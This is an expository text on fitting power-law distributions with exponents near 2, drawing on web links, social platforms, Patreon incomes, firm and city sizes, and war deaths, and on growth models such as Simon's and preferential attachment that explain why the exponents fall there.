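For website visits, most of the change in the estimated exponent comes from the formula. Newman used the continuous formula, which greatly overstates the exponent for whole numbers that start at 1. His estimate of 2.40 means that the average of ln x was 1/1.40, or 0.71. A power law restricted to whole numbers has that average when its exponent is 1.86, so the exact formula would have given an exponent below 2 even at Newman's cut-off.

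For word frequencies, the same correction lowers 2.20 to about 1.77. Raising x_min from 1 to 7 moves the estimate back up to 1.95. The correction makes almost no difference for family names, whose counts are in the thousands. Their exponent rises because the cut-off is eleven times higher, leaving only 239 names above it. Newman had suspected that the distributions of names and website visits each had two power-law regimes with slightly different exponents.

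*Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) examines the number of lines in about 18,000 security fixes to the Linux kernel and reports an exponent that rises with the size threshold, as it would for a lognormal distribution. An earlier draft gave a single exponent of 1.5, which turned out to be an average of these varying exponents.

The choice of cut-off, x_min, can change the estimated exponent considerably. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, counted how often customers of Alibaba's image service used each of 874 adapters, small add-ons that customise a model. Half the adapters appeared five times or fewer, and the most popular appeared 1,321 times. With x_min at 1, the exponent was 1.56, but a goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law. When the fit included only the 154 adapters used at least 20 times,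 the exponent was 2.04 and the test did not reject the power law. A straight line through the rank-size plot had a slope of 1.30, equivalent to an exponent of 1.77. The 2.04 estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, so it doesn't settle whether the exponent is above 2, as a finite mean requires.

The estimated exponent also rises for GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, as the sample narrows to the most popular projects. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) regressed the logarithm of a project's rank on the logarithm of its stars. The slope was 1.08 for the full sample, 1.80 for the top half and 2.24 for the top tenth. These are tail exponents, so the density exponents are 2.08, 2.80 and 3.24. A larger tail exponent means less concentration, although Koren and colleagues interpret the steeper slope as stronger concentration among the most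 popular projects. They also fitted lines to binned medians, which does not test whether the tail is a power law.

### Followers, comments and incomes

Quelle and Bovet (2024) measured nine quantities on the social network Bluesky when it had about five million users. The exponent was 1.53 for followers per user, 2.15 for the length of discussion threads, 2.50 for reposts per post and 3.70 for likes per post. They give no standard errors, and the largest observations suggest that some of the fits fail in the tail.

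The average account with at least one follower had 43, which implies about 3.5 million such accounts. If a pure power law with an exponent of 1.53 held from one follower upwards, the most popular of them would typically have more than a trillion followers, but the actual maximum was 755,584. For likes, an exponent of 3.70 and about 200 million posts imply a maximum of about a thousand, but the most-liked post had 102,123. Both exponents mostly describe the many accounts and posts with very small counts, so they are weak evidence about whether either mean would diverge.

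Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit for AI agents, opened in January 2026. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the forum's first eight months. The number of comments per post had an exponent of 2.22 among posts with at least 100 comments. During the launch phase, the tail was consistent with a pure power law with an exponent of about 2.0, but over the full eight months a lognormal or a power law with a cut-off fitted better. Earlier research on human Reddit users had found exponents of 1.7 to 1.9.

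As on the web, spam affected the largest values. De Marzo and colleagues removed 33,578 posts that bots had flooded, which made up 0.8% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments. The exponent also depends on what researchers count. For cascades of activity on the same forum, *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) found an exponent of 2.57 above a cut-off of 104, though the power law fit only marginally better than the lognormal.

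Incomes on Patreon, where people sell subscriptions to their work, follow a similar distribution. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, analysed the monthly incomes of 104,719 Patreon creators. Patreon does little to help creators find an audience, so most attract subscribers elsewhere, and the study grouped them by the one other platform they used. The exponents ran from 1.80 for YouTube to 2.35 for Twitter/X, with four platforms below 2. On most platforms, however, the very largest incomes were smaller than a pure power law predicts. Creators with large incomes were also the most likely to hide them, so Strauss and colleagues estimated the missing incomes from subscriber numbers and other data. This adds uncertainty to the upper tail, which matters most for the exponent.

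A lower exponent did not go with a higher average in these data. Creators who used YouTube earned $250 a month on average, while those who used Twitter/X earned $373, although only YouTube's fit implies an infinite mean. The sample average also depends on where the tail begins, how many people are in it, and the sample size.

Strauss and colleagues wanted to learn how platforms distribute attention, but income measures attention only indirectly. If popular creators persuade a larger fraction of their viewers to pay, so that income is proportional to attention raised to the power 1 + b, then the tail exponent of income is that of attention divided by 1 + b. For example, if attention has a density exponent of 2.2 and b is 0.5, the tail exponent falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and the density exponent of income is 1.8. Income would then have an infinite mean even though attention has a finite one.

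### Views, streams and downloads

Researchers have proposed power laws for views of videos and memes and for signatures on online petitions. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), the number of such claims keeps growing despite criticism of the methods behind them.

Some published exponents are ambiguous because they could describe either the density or the tail probability, and near 2 this can determine whether the mean is finite. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) gives a slope of about −1.5 on logarithmic axes for views of "stories" on a social platform. If this is the slope of the density, α is 1.5 and the mean is infinite; if it is the slope of the tail probability, α is 2.5 and the mean is finite. For retweets, *The nature and origin of heavy tails in retweet activity* (Mathews, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier estimate of 0.6 to 0.7. A power-law density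 with no upper cutoff can't have an exponent below 1, so this is probably a tail exponent, which would make α between 1.6 and 1.7.

Mathews and colleagues studied the delay between a tweet and its retweets. For 69% of 808 tweets, a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted these delays better than a pure power law did. They attribute the cut-off to fading interest, which would also limit how many retweets one tweet can collect.

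Lognormals often fit other kinds of popularity data as well as power laws do, or better. *The Price of Isolation* found that the slopes for viewing time, favourites and shares steepened from about 3 or 4 to 6 or 7 further into the tail, much as a lognormal's would. *Dominance or Fair Play in Social Networks?* (2025) adjusted the likes on posts for each influencer's popularity and found that, of three candidate distributions, a lognormal fit best for over 98% of influencers. *Unveiling the Listener Structure Underlying K-pop's Global Success* (2025) often could not distinguish a power law from a lognormal in music play counts from several countries.

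The available figures for AI model downloads measure concentration. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of the 714,018 models on Hugging Face accounted for 80% of all downloads. Under a pure power law, that share implies an exponent of 2.03, but the formula that converts top shares to exponents can't return a value below 2, whatever the data. The download counts are also uncertain. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) filters out downloads that appear inauthentic, and its sample of 2,875 models covers only 49.6% of downloads.

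| Platform and quantity | Sample | Exponent | Quality of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky, followers per user | about 3.5 million accounts | 1.53 | far too many followers predicted for the top accounts |
| Bluesky, likes per post | about 200 million posts | 3.70 | far too few likes predicted for the top posts |
| Moltbook, comments per post | posts with at least 100 comments | 2.22 | lognormal or cut-off fits better |
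| Moltbook, posts per community | 33,324 communities, less five default ones | 1.54 | described as a power law |
| Moltbook, subscribers per community | the same communities | 2.40 | described as heavy-tailed |
| Patreon income, YouTube creators | 104,719 creators on all platforms | 1.80 | top incomes below the power law on most platforms |
| Patreon income, Instagram creators | as above | 1.84 | as above |
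| Patreon income, Twitch creators | as above | 1.93 | as above |
| Patreon income, Facebook creators | as above | 1.94 | as above |
| Patreon income, no other platform | as above | 2.24 | as above |
| Patreon income, Twitter/X creators | as above | 2.35 | as above |
| Alibaba, uses of adapters | 154 most-used of 874 | 2.04 | power law not rejected |
| GitHub, stars per project | full sample | 2.08 | exponent rises to 3.24 for the top tenth |

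### Networks with reported exponents below 2

*Scale-free networks with an exponent less than two*, by Seyed-allaei, Bianconi and Marsili, collects networks for which earlier studies reported exponents below 2.

| Network | Nodes | Links | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnutella, a file-sharing network | 1,026 | 3,752 | 1.4 |
| Dependencies among software packages | 1,439 | 1,723 | 1.6 incoming, 1.4 outgoing |
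| E-mail | 59,912 | 86,300 | 1.8 |
| Web of words | 478,773 | 18 million | 1.5 |
| Co-authors in high-energy physics | 56,627 | 9.8 million | 1.2 |

The evidence for these exponents is weak. Seyed-allaei and colleagues list them without standard errors or goodness-of-fit tests. The two smallest networks can also have only a short tail, since a computer in a network of 1,026 can connect to at most 1,025 others. They also list an exponent of 2.5 for the Internet, while Clauset and colleagues later found 2.12 with a larger map.

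Co-author counts in the co-authorship network are also not independent, because everyone who signs a paper is linked to everyone else who signed it. One paper by 500 physicists creates about 125,000 links and gives each of them 499 co-authors.

An exponent barely above 2 isn't evidence of an infinite mean. *Analysis of a Spotify Collaboration Network for Small-World Properties* (2025) reports 2.02 for collaborations among 19,562 artists who had reached Spotify's weekly charts. Its only support for this value is a straight-line fit that explains 93% of the variance, and only 83 artists had more than 200 collaborations.

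An exponent below 2 does make a prediction that researchers can test, which is that the average number of links per node must rise as the network grows. Seyed-allaei and colleagues calculate the rate for networks in which any two nodes share at most one link and hubs connect to one another only as often as chance would dictate:

1. Call the number of nodes n and the average degree k.
2. Under these conditions, the largest degree can grow only as the square root of nk. Hubs larger than that would need several links to each other.
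3. For an exponent α below 2, the average degree grows as the largest degree raised to the power 2 − α.
4. Combining the two gives k ∝ n^((2 − α)/α).

At α = 1.5, the average degree grows as the cube root of the number of nodes, which agreed with simulations. At α = 1.8, the value reported for e-mail, the average doubles only when the number of nodes grows 512-fold, growth too slow to detect from a single map of one network.

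Researchers have measured Bluesky at two sizes, which allows a rough test of whether the average follower count rises as the network grows. Accounts with at least one follower had 43 on average in Quelle and Bovet's data and 105.8 in *A Blue Start* (2025), whose figures imply about 23 million such accounts. Between the two measurements, the number of accounts grew about 6.6-fold and the average about 2.4-fold. An exponent of 1.53 would predict almost exactly this increase in the average if the largest accounts grew in proportion to the network.

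The agreement may be a coincidence, given how poorly that exponent describes the largest accounts. A simpler explanation is that users began to follow more people. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) compared the periods before and after the site opened to the public in February 2024. The average number of followers rose from 9.6 to 20.3, while the median rose only from 3 to 4. Users tended to follow more accounts after the opening, and some followed so many straight after joining that the researchers suspected spam or automation.

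### What separates these cases from citations and book sales?

Clauset and colleagues' fits imply that the largest of the n tail observations in each data set should be about n^(1/(α − 1)) times x_min.

| Data set | Exponent | Largest value, in units of x_min | Typical largest value under the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar flares | 1.79 | 720 | 12,000 |
| Visits to websites | 1.81 | 65,000 | 650,000 |
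| Telephone calls | 2.09 | 3,100 | 40,000 |
| Internet domains | 2.12 | 120 | 380 |
| Word frequencies | 1.95 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Followers of religions | 1.8 | 270 | 100 |
| Citations | 3.16 | 56 | 44 |
| Book sales | 3.7 | 8 | 6 |

A power law with a cut-off fits the first four data sets better than a pure one, and their largest values are 3 to 17 times smaller than the pure law typically predicts. The busiest telephone number received 375,746 calls that day, about 260 a minute, but the fitted law typically predicts more than ten times as many. The largest word frequency is about half the predicted value, a gap that chance can explain. The largest values for citations and book sales are slightly above the typical prediction. Their exponents are higher, so a pure power law predicts maximum values that a real system can reach, whereas near 2 it soon predicts values too large for the system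 to produce.

The data sets with exponents near 2 also grow through links that take almost no effort or money to make, and Seyed-allaei and colleagues suggest that such links go with exponents below 2. Writing a software package takes a lot of work, but using an existing one is free, and any number of other packages can depend on it. Visits, calls and follows also take little effort, and the recipient has little need to limit them. By contrast, a scientific paper can cite only a limited number of others, and a reader has to pay for a book.

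The length of time over which a quantity accumulates may also affect its exponent. On Bluesky, quantities that build up over the life of an account, such as followers and posts written, have exponents of about 1.5, while likes, reposts and quotes, which start from zero with each post, have exponents of 2.5 or more. The exponents on Moltbook differ in the same direction, at 1.54 for posts per community and 2.22 for comments per post.

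Both patterns have exceptions. Citations in Clauset and colleagues' data had up to 16 years to accumulate, yet their exponent is above 3. Religions and solar flares both have exponents of about 1.8, although joining a religion can require a large commitment and solar flares involve no choices.

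## Why do so many exponents fall just above 2?

Many of the fitted exponents for links, calls and words lie within a few tenths of 2. This is partly because a quantity that follows a power law over its whole range must have an exponent close to 2 if its average is many times its smallest value. Growth models explain how the power law arises, but most of them set the exponent through the same ratio of average to minimum.

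### The ratio of the mean to the minimum

The mean of a power law with α above 2 is (α − 1)/(α − 2) times x_min. Calling this ratio r and solving for α gives

r = 1 + 1/(α − 2), so α = 2 + 1/(r − 1)

If the mean is 3 times the minimum, the exponent is 2.5. A ratio of 11 gives 2.1, and a ratio of 101 gives 2.01. Pages in the 2012 crawl averaged 36.8 incoming links. If their in-degrees followed one power law from a single link upwards, the exponent would be 2 + 1/35.8, or 2.03. Even a large difference in the average has little effect on the exponent. Common Crawl's averages of 12.4 and 65.5 links per domain correspond to 2.09 and 2.02.

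The formula can't return a value below 2 because it assumes that the tail has no upper cut-off. With a cut-off, exponents below 2 can give the same mean of 36.8. An exponent of 1.95 does so if the tail stops at 3.56 billion links, the number of pages in the crawl, and an exponent of 1.8 does so if the tail stops at about 110,000. A large average and a long tail therefore require an exponent near 2, but not necessarily above it.

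The formula also fails if the power law covers only part of the range. Meusel and colleagues' exponent of 2.24 for web pages describes only pages with at least 1,129 links. A power law with that exponent starting at one link would have a mean of about 5, not 36.8.

### Simon's model

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon published a growth model for word frequencies and city populations. Bornholdt and Ebel, in *World-Wide Web scaling exponent from Simon's 1955 model*, apply it to web pages. At each step, one of two things happens:

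1. With probability p, a new page appears, along with one link to it from an arbitrary page.
2. Otherwise, an existing page gains a link, and its chance of being the one is proportional to the number of links it already has.

After t steps there are t links, so a page with k links gains another in the next step with probability (1 − p)k/t. Its number of links therefore grows as t^(1 − p), and a page created at step s has about (t/s)^(1 − p) of them. It has more than x links if s is smaller than t x^(−1/(1 − p)). New pages appear at a steady rate, so the fraction of pages that old is x^(−1/(1 − p)). This is the tail probability, and the exponent of the density is

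α = 1 + 1/(1 − p)

When p is 0.1, α is 2.11. As p approaches 0, existing pages receive almost all new links, and each page's link count grows at nearly the same percentage rate as the whole web's. The tenth page to appear then has about a tenth as many links as the first, which is Zipf's law.

Bornholdt and Ebel estimated p from Broder and colleagues' two crawls. Between May and October 1999, the number of pages rose by 68 million and the number of links by 664 million. This gives a p of about 0.10 and an α of about 2.1, which matches the measured value without any fitting.

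The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Simon's formula is the mean-ratio formula with r = 1/p. In the model, pages average 1/p links and have at least one, so any power law with that average and minimum would have about the same exponent. The model also requires the average to stay constant. If p were 0.1, the average would be 10 links, but the two crawls averaged 7.2 and 7.9, which give exponents of 2.16 and 2.14. By 2012 the average had risen to 36.8, which should have lowered the exponent to 2.03, but the fitted exponent was higher than in 1999.

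The statistician Udny Yule used the same mathematics in the 1920s, before Simon's paper, to explain why a few biological genera contain very many species. In Newman's derivation, m species join existing genera for every species that founds a new one, and the exponent is 2 + 1/m. Flowering plants have about three species per genus, so m is about 2 and the predicted exponent is 2.5. The measured exponent was 2.5 ± 0.1, but Newman thinks the match is probably luck, since the model ignores extinction.

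Another objection is that old pages should have the most links in these models, but Lada Adamic and Bernardo Huberman found no correlation between age and number of links in web data. Bornholdt and Ebel argued that Simon's version avoids the problem because it specifies only how fast all pages with k links gain links as a group, so individual pages can grow at different rates. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Samukhin disagreed in *WWW and Internet models from 1955 till our days*. They had calculated the range of link counts that pages of the same age reach and found it broad in both Simon's model and its main rival, with old pages still ahead on average.

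### Copying and preferential attachment

People who write web pages don't know how many links every other page has, so it is not obvious why they would link in proportion to popularity. One explanation is the copying model, which Ravi Kumar and colleagues developed for the web. In this model, the author of a new page picks an existing page at random, copies each of its links with probability 1 − β, and otherwise links to a random page.

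A page with k incoming links is k times as likely to be on the chosen page's list as a page with one. If every page has L outgoing links and there are t pages, a page with k incoming links gains on average

(1 − β)k/t + βL/t

links from each new page. For popular pages the first term is much the larger, so their links grow as t^(1 − β). This is the growth rate in Simon's model with β in place of p, and the exponent is 1 + 1/(1 − β). An exponent of 2.1 requires β to be about 0.09.

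More generally, Vazquez (2026) explains how newcomers to a network can favour well-connected nodes without comparing every node. A newcomer who picks a random node and then moves to one of its neighbours is more likely to reach a well-connected node, because more links lead to it. Linking directly in proportion to popularity would require that comparison, which real people and pages don't make.

Physicists call growth of this kind preferential attachment. In the best-known version, by Barabási and Albert, each new node links to m existing nodes, choosing each with probability proportional to its total number of links. Every node starts with m links, and the average is 2m because each link has two ends. The ratio r is therefore 2 and the exponent is 3 for any m.

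Dorogovtsev and colleagues get lower exponents by giving every node an "initial attractiveness" A, so that the chance of gaining a link is proportional to k + A, where k counts only incoming links. If each new node brings m links, the exponent is

α = 2 + A/m

The Barabási–Albert model is the case A = m. The mean-ratio formula also gives the exponent here, if we apply it to k + A instead of k. A new page starts with k + A equal to A, and the average of k + A is m + A, so the ratio r is 1 + m/A.

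Newman sees no good reason to set A equal to m, and calculates that A would have to be about 0.2m to match an exponent of 2.2 for links to websites. In a model of citations, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price set A to 1, which gives an exponent of 2.12 with the 8.6 citations per paper in Newman's data. But the measured exponent is about 3, which requires A to be about 8.6.

Dorogovtsev and colleagues think models like these can explain only the size of the gap above 2. Their general formula adds to A the number of links that authors place at random, and neither number is known for the web. If a new page typically starts with one link and the web gains about ten links per page, the gap should be about a tenth. The models also leave out the deletion of pages, which changes the exponent. Dorogovtsev and colleagues put the half-life of a page at about six months. If the chance of gaining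 a link grows as a power of k other than 1, the result is not a power law.

Pennock, Flake and colleagues (2002), in *Winners don't take all*, combine the two kinds of linking. With probability q, a new link goes to a page chosen in proportion to its popularity; otherwise, it goes to a page chosen uniformly at random. By the same calculation as for copying, the exponent is 1 + 1/q. Their estimates of q for different kinds of commercial website imply very different tails.

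| Category | Preferential share q | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.99 | 2.01 |
| Consumer electronics | 0.94 | 2.06 |
| Antiques and collectibles | 0.86 | 2.16 |
| Health | 0.75 | 2.33 |
| Weddings | 0.65 | 2.54 |
| Photographers | 0.38 | 3.63 |

Not every part of the web, therefore, has an exponent just above 2. When several power laws are mixed, the one with the lowest exponent dominates far out in the tail, so the web as a whole could have an exponent near 2 even if most categories did not. But q is estimated from the same distributions it is meant to explain.

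### Cities and firms

The economist Xavier Gabaix proposed another explanation for the same value in *Zipf's Law for Cities* (1999). In his model, a random factor g multiplies each city's population every year, and g has the same distribution for small and large cities. If sizes are measured relative to the average city, g has a mean of 1.

Suppose the probability that a city is larger than x is Cx^(−z) for large x. A city that grows by a factor g will be larger than x next year if it is larger than x/g now, so next year's tail probability is Cx^(−z) multiplied by the average of g^z. The tail stays the same only if that average is 1, and z = 1, which corresponds to α = 2, satisfies this because the mean of g is 1.

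This process needs something to stop small cities from shrinking indefinitely. Without it, the distribution is a lognormal that gets wider every year and never settles. Gabaix adds a lower barrier, S_min. Since the barrier props up the smallest cities, the others must lose a little ground on average, which raises the tail exponent slightly above 1:

tail exponent = 1/(1 − S_min/mean size)

This is the mean-ratio formula again, where r is the mean size divided by S_min. If the barrier S_min is a tenth of the mean, then r = 10 and α = 2.11.

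Gabaix found a tail exponent of 1.005, or α = 2.005, for the 135 largest American metropolitan areas in 1991. Newman estimated α = 2.30 ± 0.05 for American cities in 2000, which would need a barrier at 23% of the mean. The average place in that census had 8,226 inhabitants, so the barrier would be about 1,900, but many towns are smaller than that. Newman mentions one with 52 inhabitants, and a barrier at that size would give α = 2.006. Gabaix's and Newman's estimates differ partly because a metropolitan area includes its suburbs, which the census otherwise lists as separate places.

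In 2004, Jan Eeckhout challenged the claim that city sizes follow a power law. He showed that a lognormal distribution fits the sizes of all 25,359 American places in the 2000 census, and that cities would develop this distribution if they grew by random factors. Moshe Levy replied that the lognormal doesn't fit the largest 0.6% of places, where more than a fifth of the population lives.

For firms, the usual reference is Robert Axtell's *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (2001), which used census data on all American firms with employees. The tail exponent for 1997 was 1.059, so α was 2.059. There were about 5.5 million firms with 105 million employees, or 19 per firm. With a minimum of one employee, the mean-ratio formula gives an α of 2.056, which is nearly the same. *Heavy Tailed but Not Zipf*, by Illenin Kondo, Logan Lewis and Andrea Stella, later used confidential census data and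 found that a lognormal fit firm sizes better than a power law, even far into the upper tail. A combination of a lognormal and a power law with an exponent further from 2 fit better still.

The table lists what each model needs in order to produce an exponent of 2.1, for which r must be 11.

| Model | Exponent | Needed for α = 2.1 | Can it be measured separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1 + 1/(1 − p) | p = 0.09 | yes, from the growth of pages and links |
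| Copying | 1 + 1/(1 − β) | β = 0.09 | in principle, by comparing pages' links |
| Barabási–Albert | 3 | impossible | no free parameter |
| Initial attractiveness | 2 + A/m | A = 0.1m | A is usually fitted |
| Pennock and colleagues | 1 + 1/q | q = 0.91 | q is fitted |
| Gabaix | 2 + 1/(r − 1) | barrier at 9% of the mean | yes, if the barrier is a real minimum size |

Only the Barabási–Albert model fixes the exponent without any parameter, and its value of 3 is wrong for the web.

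### Arguments that give 2 without growth

Exponents near 2 can arise without any growth process. Newman shows that the reciprocal of a quantity that can pass through zero has a tail with α = 2, as long as values near zero are not especially rare. He simulated a magnet whose magnetisation fluctuates around zero, and the fractional change from one reading to the next had a tail exponent of 1.98 ± 0.04.

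To explain the power law in word frequencies, the psychologist George Miller imagined a monkey hitting keys at random. The frequency of each word falls exponentially with its length, but the number of possible words grows exponentially, and together these effects produce a power law. With 26 letters and an average of one space every six strokes, Newman's formula gives α = 1.95. Clauset and colleagues found the same value for *Moby Dick*, but Miller's explanation doesn't hold up because, as Newman points out, the number of distinct words in real text doesn't grow exponentially with length.

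Corominas-Murtra and Solé (2010), in *Universality of Zipf's Law*, base their argument on entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict which item an observation belongs to. They assume that as a system gains items, its entropy stays at a fixed fraction of the maximum, somewhere between 0 and 1. As the system grows, that fraction falls to 0 if the rank-size slope is above 1 and rises to 1 if the slope is below 1. It can stay in between only if the slope approaches 1, which means the exponent approaches 2. The argument needs no mechanism, but it doesn't explain why cities or words should meet the assumption. It also holds only in the limit, so it can't be used to predict whether a real system's exponent should be 1.9 or 2.2.

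### Exponents below 2 need links that outgrow nodes

In the growth models above, the number of links per node stays constant, so the mean is finite and the exponent has to be above 2. For the exponent to stay below 2 while the largest nodes keep growing, the number of links must grow faster than the number of nodes.

Many networks do become denser. Dorogovtsev and Mendes, in *Effect of the accelerating growth of communications networks on their structure*, cite the Internet, which grew from 3,015 to 8,256 nodes between November 1997 and December 1998, while its links per node rose from 1.71 to 1.88. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review by Albert and Barabási, gives the example of scientific co-authorship, where the average number of co-authors rose throughout an eight-year period.

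Dorogovtsev and Mendes modify preferential attachment so that the number of new links per new node grows as t^a, where t is the number of nodes. A node's links then grow as t^(1 + a), faster than the network itself, and

α = 1 + 1/(1 + a)

The power a can't exceed 1, because t nodes have only about t²/2 pairs to link, so α lies between 1.5 and 2. In the 1999 web crawls a was about 0.29, which gives an α of about 1.8, well below the measured 2.1.

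Their second version explains how a network can become denser and still have an exponent above 2. The initial attractiveness of nodes rises along with the average number of links, which helps new nodes keep up. With a = 0.5 and a small amount of attractiveness, the predicted exponent was 2.24, and simulated networks of 10,000 nodes gave 2.19. The whole distribution shifts to larger values as the network grows, so the average can rise without a heavier tail. *Graph Evolution*, by Leskovec, Kleinberg and Faloutsos, has a more extreme example, in which nodes belong to nested communities and links are rarer between more distant communities. When links become rarer with distance slowly enough for the network to become denser, the rank-size slope is below 1/2, so α is above 3.

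Kahng, Park and Jeong, in *Robustness of the in-degree exponent for the world-wide web*, tried to explain why the web's exponent seemed to be the same in every crawl. In their model, the number of pages grows by a constant percentage, each new page links preferentially to m others, and existing pages keep adding and deleting links. There are two regimes:

- If the number of pages grows faster than the number of links per page, α is 2. A page's incoming links grow at the same rate as the number of pages, so a page that is older by one doubling of the web has twice as many links, and there are half as many pages of at least that age.
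- If links per page grow faster, α is 1, with a logarithmic correction, and a few famous pages attract most of the links.

In the 1999 crawls, the number of pages grew by an estimated 5.9% a month and the number of links per page by 1.7%, which puts the web in the first regime. Between 1999 and 2012 the crawls grew about 17-fold and the average number of links per page about fivefold, so the web probably stayed there.

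The exact value of 2 comes from an approximation, however. When adding up the total number of links, the calculation ignores the one incoming link that each new page starts with. If existing pages never changed their links, the model would be Yule's process, whose exponent is 2 + 1/m. The exponent therefore depends on m, though only weakly when pages have many links.

Two other models have exponents below 2 and no parameter that changes them. Seyed-allaei and colleagues consider a network of fixed size in which, at each step, a new node links to a random node and two random nodes merge. This could represent software packages, which programmers write and sometimes combine. Merging adds the two nodes' degrees, and the resulting exponent is exactly 1.5. The reported exponents for software packages, 1.6 and 1.4, are close. The number of links fits less well, since a simulated network of 1,000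 nodes had 7,696 links, more than four times as many as the larger real network.

*Scale-free networks with exponent one* (Timár, Dorogovtsev and Mendes, 2016) describes a network with fixed numbers of nodes and links. At each step, a neighbour of one end of a randomly chosen link moves its connection to the other end. Nodes gain and lose links at rates proportional to their degree, which leads to an exponent of 1. Since a pure power law with that exponent can't exist, the distribution has an exponential cut-off, whose position depends on the average degree. With no fitting, the model closely matched the distribution of friend counts among 63,731 Facebook users in New Orleans, who had 25.6 friends on average. But Facebook was growing, and its users' friends were far more likely to know one another than the model implies, so something else may have produced the same curve.

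### Which exponents can a network have?

Some lists of degrees are impossible in a simple network, where no node links to itself and no two nodes share more than one link. For example, if two nodes are linked to every other node, each remaining node has at least two links, so none can have only one. A power law with α = 1.8 starting at one link gives more than half of the nodes exactly one link, but its largest degrees would be comparable to the size of the network.

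Del Genio, Gross and Bassler (2011), in *All scale-free networks are sparse*, drew random lists of degrees from power laws and tested whether any simple network could have them. When degrees could be as large as the network allowed, the fraction of lists that a simple network could have fell to zero as the networks got larger, for every exponent between 0 and 2. They conclude that a large network must have an exponent above 2 or an upper cut-off on its degrees.

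Baek, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Fundamental Structural Constraint of Random Scale-Free Networks*, worked out how low the cut-off must be. For α between 1 and 2, the largest degree in a network of N nodes has to stay below about N^(1/α). Valigi, Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Graphicality of power-law and double power-law degree sequences*, explain the limit by counting the links of the hubs:

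1. If the largest degree is K, the number of nodes with degrees near K is about N K^(1 − α).
2. Together they have about N K^(2 − α) links, which is most of the links in the network when α is below 2.
3. The other nodes have too few links to connect to all of these, so the hubs must mostly link to one another.
4. The number of pairs of hubs is about N² K^(2 − 2α), and this is at least as large as the number of links only if K^α is at most N.

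In a network of a million nodes with α = 1.8, the largest degree can be at most about 2,000. When α is above 2, ordinary nodes have most of the links and can supply enough of them to the hubs, so no such limit applies.

The limit takes effect only gradually as networks grow. Valigi and colleagues simulated lists of up to ten million degrees and found that many that would be impossible in an infinite network were still possible at that size. An exponent below 2 in a network of a few thousand nodes therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

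These results apply to undirected networks. On the web, a page with millions of incoming links needs no outgoing links, so hubs don't have to link to one another. The constraint is instead the number of links that people and software put on each page. If in-degrees in the 2012 crawl had followed a power law with α = 1.8 from one link up to the size of the crawl, the average page would have needed about 320 outgoing links, almost nine times the actual average of 36.8.

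## If every real quantity is bounded, what does an infinite mean describe?

No website can receive links from more sites than exist, and no war can kill more people than are alive. A quantity with a largest possible value has a finite mean whatever its exponent, so a fitted power law with α of 2 or less can't hold for arbitrarily large values. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, raise this objection to their own fit. Their power law for war deaths has an infinite mean, and they write that without an upper limit, the annihilation of the human species would be only a matter of time. Chen and Wang consider the same objection in finance, where no loss can exceed the total amount of money in the world.

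Every quantity in the examples so far is bounded, so its mean is finite. But we can know the mean is finite without knowing its size, which near α = 2 depends on where the tail ends.

### How much does the bound matter?

Suppose a quantity follows a power law from x_min up to a bound b and never exceeds b. In the cases below, its mean is then within 0.1% of M(b), the partial integral that diverges as b grows.

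| α | Mean if the tail stops at 10^6 x_min | Mean if it stops at 10^9 x_min | Mean with no bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000 x_min | 31,600 x_min | infinite |
| 1.9 | 26.8 x_min | 62.5 x_min | infinite |
| 2.0 | 13.8 x_min | 20.7 x_min | infinite |
| 2.1 | 8.2 x_min | 9.6 x_min | 11 x_min |
| 2.5 | 3.0 x_min | 3.0 x_min | 3 x_min |

The mean of a bounded power law changes smoothly as α passes through 2. With the bound at 10^6 x_min, the mean is 14.7 x_min at α = 1.99 and 13.0 x_min at α = 2.01. The mean depends more strongly on the bound as α falls. Raising that bound a thousandfold adds 17% to the mean at α = 2.1, 50% at α = 2 and 133% at α = 1.9, and at α = 1.5 it makes the mean 32 times larger.

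The bound is usually the hardest number to estimate from the data. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) estimated α = 1.53 ± 0.07 for the 51 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that had at least 7,061 battle deaths. The mean for such wars would be about 0.7 million deaths if that law stopped at 100 million, 1.9 million if it stopped at 800 million, and 5.6 million if it stopped at 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive. The largest war in the data, the Second World War, had 16.6 million battle deaths, so the data are consistent with all three bounds.

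### Hard, exponential and natural cut-offs

World population is a hard bound, beyond which the probability is exactly zero. Many tails bend downwards well before such a limit, and the usual model is an exponential cut-off, which multiplies the density by e^(−x/x_c). Values above x_c can still occur, but at 10 x_c the density is about 22,000 times lower than under the pure power law. With x_c at 10^6 x_min, the mean is 25.1 x_min at α = 1.9, 13.2 x_min at α = 2 and 8.0 x_min at α = 2.1, all within 7% of the means for a hard bound at the same point. When α is near 2, the mean therefore depends much more on the position of the cut-off than on its shape.

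A process can produce a cut-off far below any physical limit. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) measured year-to-year changes in a conflict's battle deaths. In the data for 1946 to 2008, a tenfold or hundredfold increase was about as likely as a decrease of the same size. Very large civil wars, however, tended to de-escalate, which limits their total size. Wars between states showed no such tendency. A power law fitted to civil wars would therefore have an upper cut-off far below the limit set by population.

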